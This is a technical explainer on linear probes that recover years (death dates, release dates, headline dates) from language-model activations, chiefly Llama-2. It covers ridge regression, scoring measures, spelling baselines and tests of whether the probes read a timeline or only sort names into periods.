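# Linear Year Directions in Language Model Activations

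## Activations, linear probes and what a year direction is

A year direction is a list of weights that converts a language model's internal state into an estimate of a year. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and it computes long lists of numbers to make each prediction. When Llama-2-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, processes only the name "Dante Alighieri", it holds 8,192 numbers for the end of the name partway through its computation. Multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the products gives an estimate of the year Dante died, which was 1321. The same weights are used for Cleopatra and Carl Sagan. Researchers fit the weights after the model is trained, using people whose death years they know, and then test them on names they didn't use for fitting.

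Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for historical figures, for songs, films and books, and for newspaper headlines. They concluded that language models hold some basic ingredients of a model of the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran part of the work and accepted that the weighted sum works, but took the more deflationary view that much of its accuracy comes from the words that tend to appear near a name.

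### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while a rarer name breaks into several. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) give the example of Mand-el-bro-t in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. Barenholtz ran the historical names through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, and 97% of them split into more than one token, with a median of three.

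Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) from a lookup table. It then passes through the model's layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the part known as an MLP, a small neural network, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term residual stream for the running total, which is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For token i after layer ℓ,

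hᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output) at token i.

The value of this total for one token at one layer is an activation. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B.

The architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum can recover a date from the residual stream, even though the stream is itself a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that each term in the stream depends, through non-linear steps, on the terms before it, so a vector added at one layer changes all the later terms in ways that no simple formula predicts. We know that a weighted sum can recover a date only from experiments on trained models.

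The choice of which token's activation to read matters because attention in these models draws only on the current token and earlier ones, so the activation at "Louis" is the same whether "Armstrong" or "XIV" comes next. The last token of a name is the first position at which the whole name is available, and several earlier studies, listed in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), found that information about a person or place concentrates there.

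Probing the last token is a sensible convention, but it can miss information. Morand and colleagues learned a vector that prompts a model to write out a name from its last-token activation alone. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced 64% of names exactly this way, against 93% when it could also attend to the original text. So the last token often lacks the full spelling. A year probe doesn't need the spelling, but the result suggests that a weak score at one token may mean only that the information is at another. With headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got better dates by probing the full stop after the headline than by probing its last word.

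### The linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the values in an activation, plus a constant:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the values, w₁ to w_d the weights, b the constant (the intercept) and ŷ the predicted year. Suppose a miniature model had activations of only three numbers, and that for some name the activation was h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1). With weights (120, −50, 200) and an intercept of 1500, the prediction is

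0.8 × 120 + (−0.2) × (−50) + 1.1 × 200 + 1500 = 96 + 10 + 220 + 1500 = 1826.

The three weights form a vector in the same space as the activation, called the year direction. If an activation moves one unit along it, the predicted year rises by the length of the weight vector, here about 239 years. Moving at right angles to it doesn't change the prediction. For example, the activation (1.3, 1.0, 1.1) is quite different from the first one but also gives 1826. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another (language, profession, sex, fame) can vary without affecting the prediction, as long as it varies at right angles to the year direction.

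Probes are older than the models in question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates their heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. Many of those properties were categories, whereas years have an order and distances between them, so researchers can ask whether activations represent them along a timeline.

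To choose the weights one needs examples. Let A be a table with a row for each of n names and a column for each of the d values in an activation, and let Y be the column of known years. Ordinary least squares picks the weights W that make the sum of squared errors, ‖Y − AW‖², as small as it can be. Ridge regression, the method that Gurnee and Tegmark used, adds a charge for large weights and minimises

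‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the charge. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, and hence

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

AᵀA is a d-by-d matrix of how the columns of activation values vary together, and AᵀY is how each column varies with the year. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula leaves out the intercept, but subtracting the averages from A and Y before the fit accounts for it.

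The penalty matters because the probe has many weights relative to the number of training names. The collection of historical figures has 37,539 names, about four-fifths of them for fitting, and a probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights, so there are fewer than four training names per weight. Many of the columns also carry nearly the same information. Plain least squares can then give one column a huge positive weight and a nearly identical column a huge negative one, which fits accidents of the training names and fails on new ones. Ridge regression limits this by multiplying the least-squares weight along a direction by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the total squared variation of the training activations along that direction. A direction with large variation keeps almost all its weight, while one with little variation loses most of it.

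Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they predicted each training name's year from a fit to all the other training names, then kept the λ with the smallest errors. They did not use the test names in this step either.

Even so, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can succeed by memorising the identity of words, and that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to detect this. Testing a date probe on new names mostly prevents the problem, since memorising a label for Dante doesn't help with Cleopatra. But different names can still share parts. Song and book titles in the Gurnee and Tegmark collection include the artist or author, so a probe trained on half of Stephen King's novels could date the other half more easily. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all of a creator's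 works on the same side of the train-test split.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used another method, partial least squares, a regression that finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the target. Their target was the year the model states when asked, such as 1902 for the birth of the philosopher Karl Popper, whether or not that year is correct. Seven directions accounted for 91% of the variation in the birth years that Llama-2-13B gave, and the same procedure with shuffled years found nothing. The stated year is arguably a better target than the true one for studying what the model has stored, because a probe for true dates scores worse whenever the model is wrong. The result also suggests that a single year direction is a slight idealisation, since several directions together capture some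 information that the best single one misses.

### Scoring a probe, and what the score means in years

Four invented people are enough to show the three measures that Gurnee and Tegmark report.

| True year | Predicted year | Error in years | Other predictions that lie closer to the true year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1400 | 200 | 0 of 3 |
| 1500 | 1450 | 50 | 1 of 3 |
| 1700 | 1500 | 200 | 1 of 3 |
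| 1900 | 1600 | 300 | 0 of 3 |

R² compares the squared errors with those of a lazy forecaster who always answers with the average year:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true year, ŷ its prediction and ȳ the average of the true years. A perfect probe scores 1, the lazy forecaster scores 0, and anything worse than the lazy forecaster is negative. The four predictions above score about 0.36, which is poor, because they huddle too close together.

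Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the order of the predictions matches the order of the true years. It replaces each true year and each prediction with its rank, then correlates the ranks. A score of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means complete reversal. The predictions in the table are in perfect order, so they score 1. A high rank correlation with a low R² means that the probe gets the order right but the scale wrong.

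Proximity error is the share of predictions that lie closer to a person's true year than the prediction for that person does, averaged over everyone. In the table it is (0 + ⅓ + ⅓ + 0)/4, or about 0.17. Perfect predictions give 0, and predictions unrelated to the true years give about 0.5. The measure accounts for how densely people are spread over time. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people for each decade. The collection has roughly that many deaths per decade from 1600 to 1814, but only about 33 per decade from the tenth century BC to AD 1150. An error of a century therefore spans some 3,500 people around 1750 but very few in the ancient world.

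None of these numbers is in years, and R² in particular is easy to misread. Its definition gives a conversion:

typical error = spread of the true dates × √(1 − R²)

Here "spread" means the standard deviation, and "typical" error means the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. If death years have a standard deviation of 450 years, the largest Llama-2 model's R² of 0.835 leaves a typical error of 450 × 0.41, or a little over 180 years. That standard deviation is about right for the historical figures (Barenholtz gives 482 years for one part of the test names and 396 for the rest). If release dates are spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, their standard deviation is 70/√12, or about 20 years, and the same model's R² of 0.885 leaves a typical error of about 7 years. The error for death years is some 26 times larger, although the two scores are similar. For headlines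 spread evenly over 2010–2020, the model's lower score of 0.746 would leave a typical error of only about a year and a half.

These figures are illustrations, and the formula doesn't show how unevenly the real errors are distributed. When Barenholtz refitted the death-year probe on Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.78, which by the same arithmetic implies a root-mean-square error of about 210 years. The median error was 95 years, whereas it would be near 140 if the errors followed a bell curve. The probe is therefore more accurate for most names than R² suggests, and a minority of very large errors accounts for much of the gap between R² and 1.

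### What the sum might be reading

A probe can recover a date from word vectors alone, without a language model processing the name. Static embeddings, which predate models like Llama, assign each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, 300 numbers each, ignoring word order, and fitted the same ridge probe to the result. Whatever this probe recovers is available from word co-occurrence. People of one era share events, titles and vocabulary, so the probe should have some success, and its score is a baseline for judging a language model's score.

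Beyond that minimum, the finding has two competing interpretations. On the timeline reading, the model represents many kinds of item on one shared, ordered time coordinate, and the probe detects this existing order. On the lookup reading, the model retrieves a date or period for each entity separately, and the probe creates the common order.

Gurnee and Tegmark stated the worry behind the lookup reading for countries and latitude, but it also applies to time. Suppose a model has one on/off feature for each century, all at right angles to one another, and no feature for order. A probe can give the seventeenth-century feature a weight of 1650, the eighteenth 1750, the nineteenth 1850, and so on. Its predictions will typically be off by about 29 years, because dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 100/√12. If the standard deviation of all the dates is 450 years, that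 gives an R² of 0.996. However, the order comes entirely from the researcher's labels. If the researcher shuffled the centuries at random, so that the nineteenth came before the seventeenth, a probe could fit the same activations just as well. A high R² on new names from familiar centuries therefore does not distinguish this model from one with a real timeline.

The two readings predict different results on other tests. If the model has a shared year coordinate, a probe should be able to place people in time even when their century was missing from its training examples, and a probe trained on one kind of item should be able to date another kind. There would be no reason to expect either result if the model only had a separate feature for each century.

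A model could also combine a lookup with a timeline. It might recall each person's date through a separate stored association, one for Dante and another for Sagan, and still write every answer into the same coordinate of the residual stream, where later layers could compare them. Heinzerling and Inui make a similar suggestion for Llama-2-7B, that different numeric properties may share a region of activation space that encodes a general range from small to large, which the context then turns into years, metres or inhabitants. They regard this as a hypothesis that needs more work.

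A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the year direction. Later layers read the residual stream through their own weights, which don't appear in the ridge formula. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the date. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with grammar in *Beyond Decodability*. A probe that seems to find parts of speech may really be detecting which word is present, since most words belong mainly to one part of speech. Similarly, a year probe could be detecting a name's language or typical vocabulary rather than its century.

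Experiments on other properties have also found a gap between what a probe can read from activations and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, and split the activations into thousands of smaller features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had only twelve in common. Deleting shared features flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27% of statements, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Over five repetitions, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order was the same each time. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts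 in Language Models* (2026) often found a clearer gap in Qwen3 14B. A linear readout recovered which category a concept belongs to, but the directions behind that readout had only weak control over the words the model produced.

Neither experiment involved dates, and a year direction could well behave differently. Researchers can test this by changing the activation along the direction and checking whether the model's answer changes. Heinzerling and Inui did this and shifted the birth year the model gave for Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929 and beyond.

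## Dating people, artworks and headlines from Llama-2 activations

Much of the later work on year directions uses the data from Gurnee and Tegmark's ICLR 2024 paper. They built three datasets of places and three of dated items, and released all six with their code. The dated items cover three thousand years of deaths, seventy years of songs, films and books, and about a decade of news.

### The three date sets

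| Set | Items | Date to predict | Range | Example of the text given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Blanche of Castile |
| Artworks (songs, films, books) | 31,321 | release date | 1950 to 2020 | Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 2010 to 2020 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj |

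The historical figures come from a published database of 1.22 million notable people. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people per decade, choosing the most famous. They estimated fame by the number of a person's entry in Wikidata, a public database that numbers its entries roughly in order of creation, and they call this measure imperfect. Most ancient and early medieval decades fall far short of the limit, so it rarely excluded anyone from antiquity, while people from more recent periods, such as the eighteenth century, had to be among the 350 best known of their decade.

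The artworks come from DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped works whose pages had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. Most of the remaining works are songs. Since many titles are generic, the model also receives the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". Gurnee and Tegmark split the works by creator so that the probe can't date a song from the artist's other songs. This gives 24,884 works for fitting and 6,437 for testing.

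For the headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark started with thirty years of the newspaper and tried to keep only those describing events that could be dated. They kept headlines from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five desks (foreign, national, politics, Washington and obituaries), and removed any that contained a question mark. Headlines test something different from names, because the day a headline appeared is usually not a well-known fact and has to be inferred from the people and events in the text. Social distancing in the headline about pilgrims, for example, suggests 2020.

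The filters on people and artworks favour well-known items, which probably flatters the scores, since models date obscure names less accurately.

### A separate probe for every set and every layer

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each item through the base versions of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and no extra training for chat. They saved the activation of the item's last token after every layer and fitted a separate ridge probe for each combination of model, set and layer. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so the three date sets alone required 456 probes. Because the probes were fitted separately, good scores on all three sets show that each kind of item has a year direction, but not that the direction is the same for all of them. Testing that requires applying a probe to kinds of item it wasn't fitted on.

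In each Llama-2 model, accuracy rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) refitted release dates on Llama-2-7B using 29,503 of the artworks, half of them held out for testing, and found the same curve.

Gurnee and Tegmark started at layer 1, but Barenholtz also probed layer 0, which holds the token vectors from the lookup table before any attention. The activation of a name's last token at this layer contains nothing about the rest of the name. For Llama-2-7B and death years, R² was 0.31, so even the last token of a name carries some information about when the person lived. When Barenholtz averaged the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in the name, R² rose to 0.52. By layer 24 it was 0.78. Combining information from all of a name's tokens therefore explains part of the increase, but later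 processing adds at least as much.

The plateau is quite flat. Barenholtz picked layer 24 using names set aside from the training data, while Gurnee and Tegmark report about layer 19, and the two scores differ by less than 0.01. The residual stream is a running total, so anything an early layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. One would expect a plateau if the first half of the layers write most of the date information and the second half mostly leave it unchanged.

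### Scores, model size and the Pythia gap

Gurnee and Tegmark compared models using the layer 60% of the way through each one. Each cell gives the R² on test items, first for the linear probe and then for a small nonlinear probe.

| Set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
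| Headlines | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

Larger models do better on every set. The typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so we can calculate the percentage reduction in error from the R² values without knowing the spread of the dates. Increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters cuts the typical error only modestly, by about an eighth for historical figures and about a quarter for artworks and headlines.

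Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy again rose with size, but the Pythia models did much worse than the Llama-2 models. They suspected this was because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. This is plausible, because a model can hardly store the dates of people who barely appear in its training text. But the two families were also trained on different texts and split names into tokens differently, which could also contribute to the gap.

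In Barenholtz's rerun, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.70 on death years with a median error of 133 years, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.78 with a median error of 95 years. The Llama model has longer activations, which give the probe more weights to fit and could have explained part of the gap. To check, Barenholtz reduced both models' activations to their 300 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The scores were then 0.67 and 0.76, so the extra weights were not the main cause. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more training text from that of a larger model.

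A score is also less impressive if the text itself contains clues to the date. For example, a name containing "of", such as Blanche of Castile, is more likely to be medieval than modern, and a headline containing "Trump" is unlikely to be from 2011. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well spelling alone predicts the dates. Garg counted the groups of two to four characters in each item and trained several predictors on those counts, using the same strings and split as the original study.

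Garg then asked what share of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained the published probes recover:

share recovered = (probe R² − spelling R²) / (1 − spelling R²)

For historical figures and Llama-2-7B, this is (0.785 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.46.

| Set | R² from spelling alone | Share recovered, Llama-2-7B | Share recovered, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
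| Artworks | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The artwork result is the strongest of the three by this measure. Llama-2-7B scores almost the same on people and artworks, but spelling predicts death years fairly well and release dates hardly at all. Garg suggests that the creator split may explain this, since letter patterns from one artist's titles don't help with another's. The table also makes model size look more important for headlines. The smallest model does only slightly better than spelling, while the largest explains more than half of what spelling leaves unexplained.

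These shares are rough. The formula assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is surely false for many headlines and makes the shares too low. But a better predictor using only the text would raise the spelling score and lower the shares.

### What the nonlinear probe shows

A linear probe can only add up weighted values. If a model stored dates in a more complicated form, for instance with the meaning of one value depending on another, a linear probe would miss some of the information. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also fitted a small neural network to the same activations:

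ŷ = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the activation, and W₁ turns it into 256 intermediate values. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W₂ combines the results into a year, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. On Llama-2-7B this probe has about a million weights, compared with about 4,000 for the linear probe.

The nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear probe in four of the nine comparisons, never by more than 0.014, and scored almost 0.1 lower on headlines with Llama-2-7B. A nonlinear probe can copy any linear probe exactly with two of its 256 intermediate values, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The lower score on headlines must therefore come from the fitting, most likely because a million weights are too many for some 20,000 training headlines.

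The comparison supports the fairly narrow claim that, at this depth and with this many examples, a weighted sum recovers about as much of the date as a small network can. Gurnee and Tegmark take it as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, though they add the weaker reading that time is "at the very least" linearly decodable. The weaker reading is safer, because the imagined model with one feature per century and no timeline would also pass this test.

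An ordinary probe fixes the target, the year, and finds the weights that best predict it. Modell's method searches for the weights and the target together, looking for the smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best. That function could have been one that barely changes before 1980 and then rises steeply, or one that rises and falls with the decades. At every layer of Llama-2-7B, the best-predicted function of the release date was very close to the year itself, so the calendar year is a good target for release dates and not just a convenient one. For places in the United States, by contrast, the method found functions of location that were easier to predict than latitude or longitude. The method also found further functions of the release date that a weighted sum can predict, so the year direction is only part of what the activations contain about time.

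Neither test shows whether the years are evenly spaced inside the model, because a probe trained on labelled years will stretch or squeeze its scale to fit the labels. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with ordinary numbers. Along the main direction in which the activations varied, found without labels, large numbers were crowded together in several models, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. Partial least squares, which uses the labels, did not reveal this crowding. A ridge probe for years could hide uneven spacing in the same way.

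### How the prompt changes the score

Attention lets a name's activation depend on the words before it, so a prompt could make the date easier or harder to read from it. Gurnee and Tegmark recorded activations with different text before each item and compared the results with those for the item alone.

Asking for the date, such as by putting "What was the release date of" before a title, made little or no difference. This makes sense because the model processes a name without access to any question that comes after it, so retrieving many facts at that point is useful whether or not the prompt has already asked for them.

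Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. They drew new tokens for every item, so the effect acts as noise that differs from name to name, which the probe's intercept can't absorb. Writing the name in capitals also lowered the score, but by less. Names in capitals usually split into more and rarer tokens, which are probably harder for the early layers to combine into a familiar name.

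Probing the full stop after a headline was the only change that clearly helped. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the activation at the full stop contains a summary of the sentence before it. The activation at a headline's last word, such as "Hajj", has to help predict the next word as well as hold any information about the news.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, got better probe predictions from full questions, such as "What is the area of Texas?", than from bare names, such as "Texas". The average rank correlation between predictions and true values rose from 0.736 to 0.818 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.728 to 0.766 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that questions don't help. The averages mix years of birth, death and career start with areas, populations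 and other properties of places. Takagi and colleagues also took the activation at the end of the prompt, which for a full question comes after the name, so the gain may come from the later token, as with the full stop, rather than the question.

Probes also date artworks less accurately when the model is told to play a character. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. They asked the models for the release dates of the artworks in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, either plainly or with an instruction to play a historical figure such as Marilyn Monroe. Role-play raised the probes' root-mean-square error from 7.3 to 7.7 years for Llama and from 8.2 to 8.9 years for Gemma.

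Bai and colleagues argue that role-play shifts the models' representation of time and that this shift explains why the models also answer worse. This explanation is doubtful for artworks. Role-play reduced Llama's accuracy on whether a work came out in a given year from 85.0% to 38.6%, but it added only 0.4 years of probe error, which seems far too little to account for the drop. In a second test, on the terms of US presidents, the shift was much larger. Llama's error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years, while the order of the predictions stayed almost perfect. However, this test had only 277 questions, and each one gave the president's number, as in "the 16th U.S. president", so the correct order was already in the prompt.

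### Results on newer models

Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no rerun of the three date sets on an open-weight model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest match is Bai and colleagues' artworks test on two models from 2024. Without role-play, the rank correlation between predicted and true release dates was 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Gemma 2 9B.

Bai and colleagues give the number of test works in each five-year period, which makes it possible to convert their errors into an approximate R². More than half of the works date from 2000 or later, and the standard deviation of the release dates is about 17 years, somewhat less than if the works were spread evenly over the seven decades. An error of 7.3 years for Llama 3.1 8B then corresponds to an R² of about 0.81, and 8.2 years for Gemma 2 9B to about 0.77, compared with 0.788 for Llama-2-7B. The prompts and the training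 of the models differ, so small differences mean little, but the newer models of similar size are clearly in the same range. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on some 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as Llama-2. If the amount of text explains the gap between Pythia and Llama-2, the benefit of more text seems to have tapered off by Llama 3.1, at least for well-known artworks.

Bai and colleagues also computed the rank correlation within each five-year period. It never exceeded 0.31, and they conclude that the model encodes time in relative rather than exact terms. But dates within a five-year window have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 years, so if the typical error is 7 years, the expected correlation is a little under 0.2, close to the average of 0.18 over their fourteen periods. The low correlations therefore follow from the size of the error and are not further evidence about how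 the model represents time.

Takagi and colleagues fitted partial least squares probes for years in people's lives, such as birth year, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. They fitted each probe on 1,000 people and tested it on 402 people whose years of birth, death and career start were all available. When they used a birth-year probe to rank people by the start of their careers, the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B rose quickly up to about layer 10 of 32 and then levelled off. The curve has the same shape as in Llama-2 but flattens somewhat earlier.

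Researchers have often deliberately kept using Llama-2, an older model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fits birth-year probes on Llama-2-7B because Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that moving the model's activations along a direction can change its answers about birth years. If moving activations along a new probe's direction fails to change the answer, the problem is with the probe, since a usable direction is known to exist.

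Studies of newer models have mostly looked at other aspects of time:

- *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) covers Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, along with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It uses transcoders, which replace a model's MLP with a much wider network in which few units are active at once, so that single units are easier to interpret. In Gemma, some units in layers 4 to 7 respond to written years in general. A unit in layer 4 already responds to names of contemporary public figures, and some in layer 14 seem to respond to people and events of particular years.
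- Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied temporal horizon, meaning how far a task or plan reaches into the future, in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The position along their probe direction grew roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, with an average R² above 0.90.
- An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, looked at the writing styles of different eras and found that they form a continuous path in the activations, with a similar shape for Chinese and English.

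These results make it more likely that ordered representations of time are common across model families, but they don't measure how accurately one could date Dante or a Queen song from a 2026 model's activations.

### A time axis from a few early and late texts

Ridge probes need access to a model's activations and thousands of dated examples. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs neither. It uses embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector and are used mainly in search engines. Companies such as OpenAI and Voyage AI sell access to these models without revealing their internal workings.

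The method starts with K early texts and K late texts, called seeds. Subtracting the early vectors from the late ones gives a time axis, and every other text gets a score for how closely its vector c points along that axis:

d = (sum of the K late vectors) − (sum of the K early vectors)

score(c) = c·d / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with one early seed at (0.8, 0.6) and one late seed at (0.6, 0.8). The axis is then (−0.2, 0.2). A text at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0, halfway between the seeds. A text at (0.65, 0.76) scores about 0.08, so it counts as later. The scores put the texts in order but don't give their years.

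The seed axis is not fitted, which is also a weakness. It includes any difference between the late and early seeds, such as topic or author, whereas a ridge probe can learn from thousands of examples to ignore differences unrelated to dates. Averaging over several seeds reduces this problem. Feuerstein and colleagues found that the scores were unstable with one pair and became reliable only with three or more.

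Their first dataset was the State of the Union speeches of US presidents from 1988 to 2019. They measured the order with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of speeches in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order. With three pairs of seeds, the results were:

| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 (Voyage AI) | ada-002 (OpenAI) |
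|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

These high values may partly reflect who is speaking, because the speeches come in blocks by president. With one speech a year, there are 32 speeches by six presidents. A method that recognised only the speaker, put the presidents in the right order and shuffled each president's own speeches would average a τ of 0.81 on the full set, slightly more than the better of the two models. It would average 0.69 on the Republican speeches alone and 0.53 on the Democratic ones. The actual scores within each party are higher, so the axis probably captures some order within presidencies. But each party has only 16 speeches, six of which are seeds. If the seeds count towards the ranking, they also raise the score.

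The second dataset avoids the problem of speakers. Feuerstein and colleagues took the world news section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025, about 2,000 days, and averaged the vectors of all the articles from each day, using only titles and subtitles. Here they left the seeds out of the ranking. They also compared three ways of choosing seeds:

- the first and last days of the period;
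- random days, sorted so that the earlier half served as early seeds and the later half as late seeds;
- random days assigned to the early and late groups regardless of date, as a control.

If the axis tracks time, the control should give correlations near zero. The first and last days gave high correlations for all the embedding models, and with many seeds the sorted random days gave even higher ones. The sorted days clearly beat the control, although Feuerstein and colleagues give no exact figure for the control. The order therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar about the first and last days.

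The axis could order days between its early and late seeds but not days before or after them. Seeds close to the days in question worked better than seeds from the whole period. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows the drift of news topics and is not a universal time axis. When they removed years, events and people's names from texts, the order still emerged, but they describe this result as preliminary.

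A curved arrangement of dates could produce the same limits. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports such a curve for written years from 1525 to 2524 in three embedding models, including Qwen3-embedding-8B, with years in the distant past and future close together. A straight line between two points on a gentle curve puts the points between them in the right order, but beyond those two points the curve can bend away from the line.

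## Does the probe read a timeline or sort names into periods?

A ridge probe learns from its training labels how to map activations to years, so it could accurately predict when people lived even if the model didn't represent years in order. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own result because they expected Llama-2 to have a nearly independent on/off feature for each country. A probe could predict locations from those features, and it could predict years from separate century features in the same way.

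### How well sorting alone would score

As calculated earlier, a probe that always guessed the middle of the right century would have a typical error of about 29 years and an R² of 0.996, without ordering the names within any century. Barenholtz measured the share of variation in the real test names that lies between centuries and also got 0.996.

Barenholtz used a much cruder sorting, dividing the figures into three eras (before AD 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400). The era alone accounts for 0.80 of the variation in death years, slightly more than the 0.78 for the probe on Llama-2-7B. So a score around 0.8 doesn't even show that a model can tell the sixteenth century from the nineteenth.

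The problem is the same over shorter ranges. If dates are spread evenly over a range divided into k equal periods, knowing only the period gives an R² of 1 − 1/k². That is 0.98 for the seven decades of artworks and 0.99 for the ten years of headlines. All the published scores are well below these values, so R² can't rule out sorting for any of the three sets.

### Leaving out one century, decade or year

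Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tested whether a probe could date items from a period missing from its training examples. They left out one century at a time for historical figures, one decade for artworks and one year for headlines. Each time, they fitted a new probe and measured its proximity error on the missing period. For comparison, they measured the error on test items from the same period using a probe whose training examples included other items from that period. The table gives both errors averaged over all periods, first with the period included in training and then with it left out.

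| Set | Period left out | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | one century | 0.129 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.126 | 0.115 → 0.119 |
| Artworks | one decade | 0.147 → 0.158 | 0.141 → 0.152 | 0.105 → 0.122 |
| Headlines | one year | 0.258 → 0.264 | 0.223 → 0.235 | 0.182 → 0.200 |

The errors rise in every case, but not by much. They should rise far more if the model had one feature per period. For example, a model might have exactly one feature for each of the ten centuries from 1000 to 2000, with equal numbers of people in each century. If the eighteenth century is left out of training, its feature is off for every training name. Ridge regression then gives that feature a weight of zero, since any other weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. For everyone from the eighteenth century, the probe predicts the intercept, which is the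 average year of the other nine centuries, 1472.

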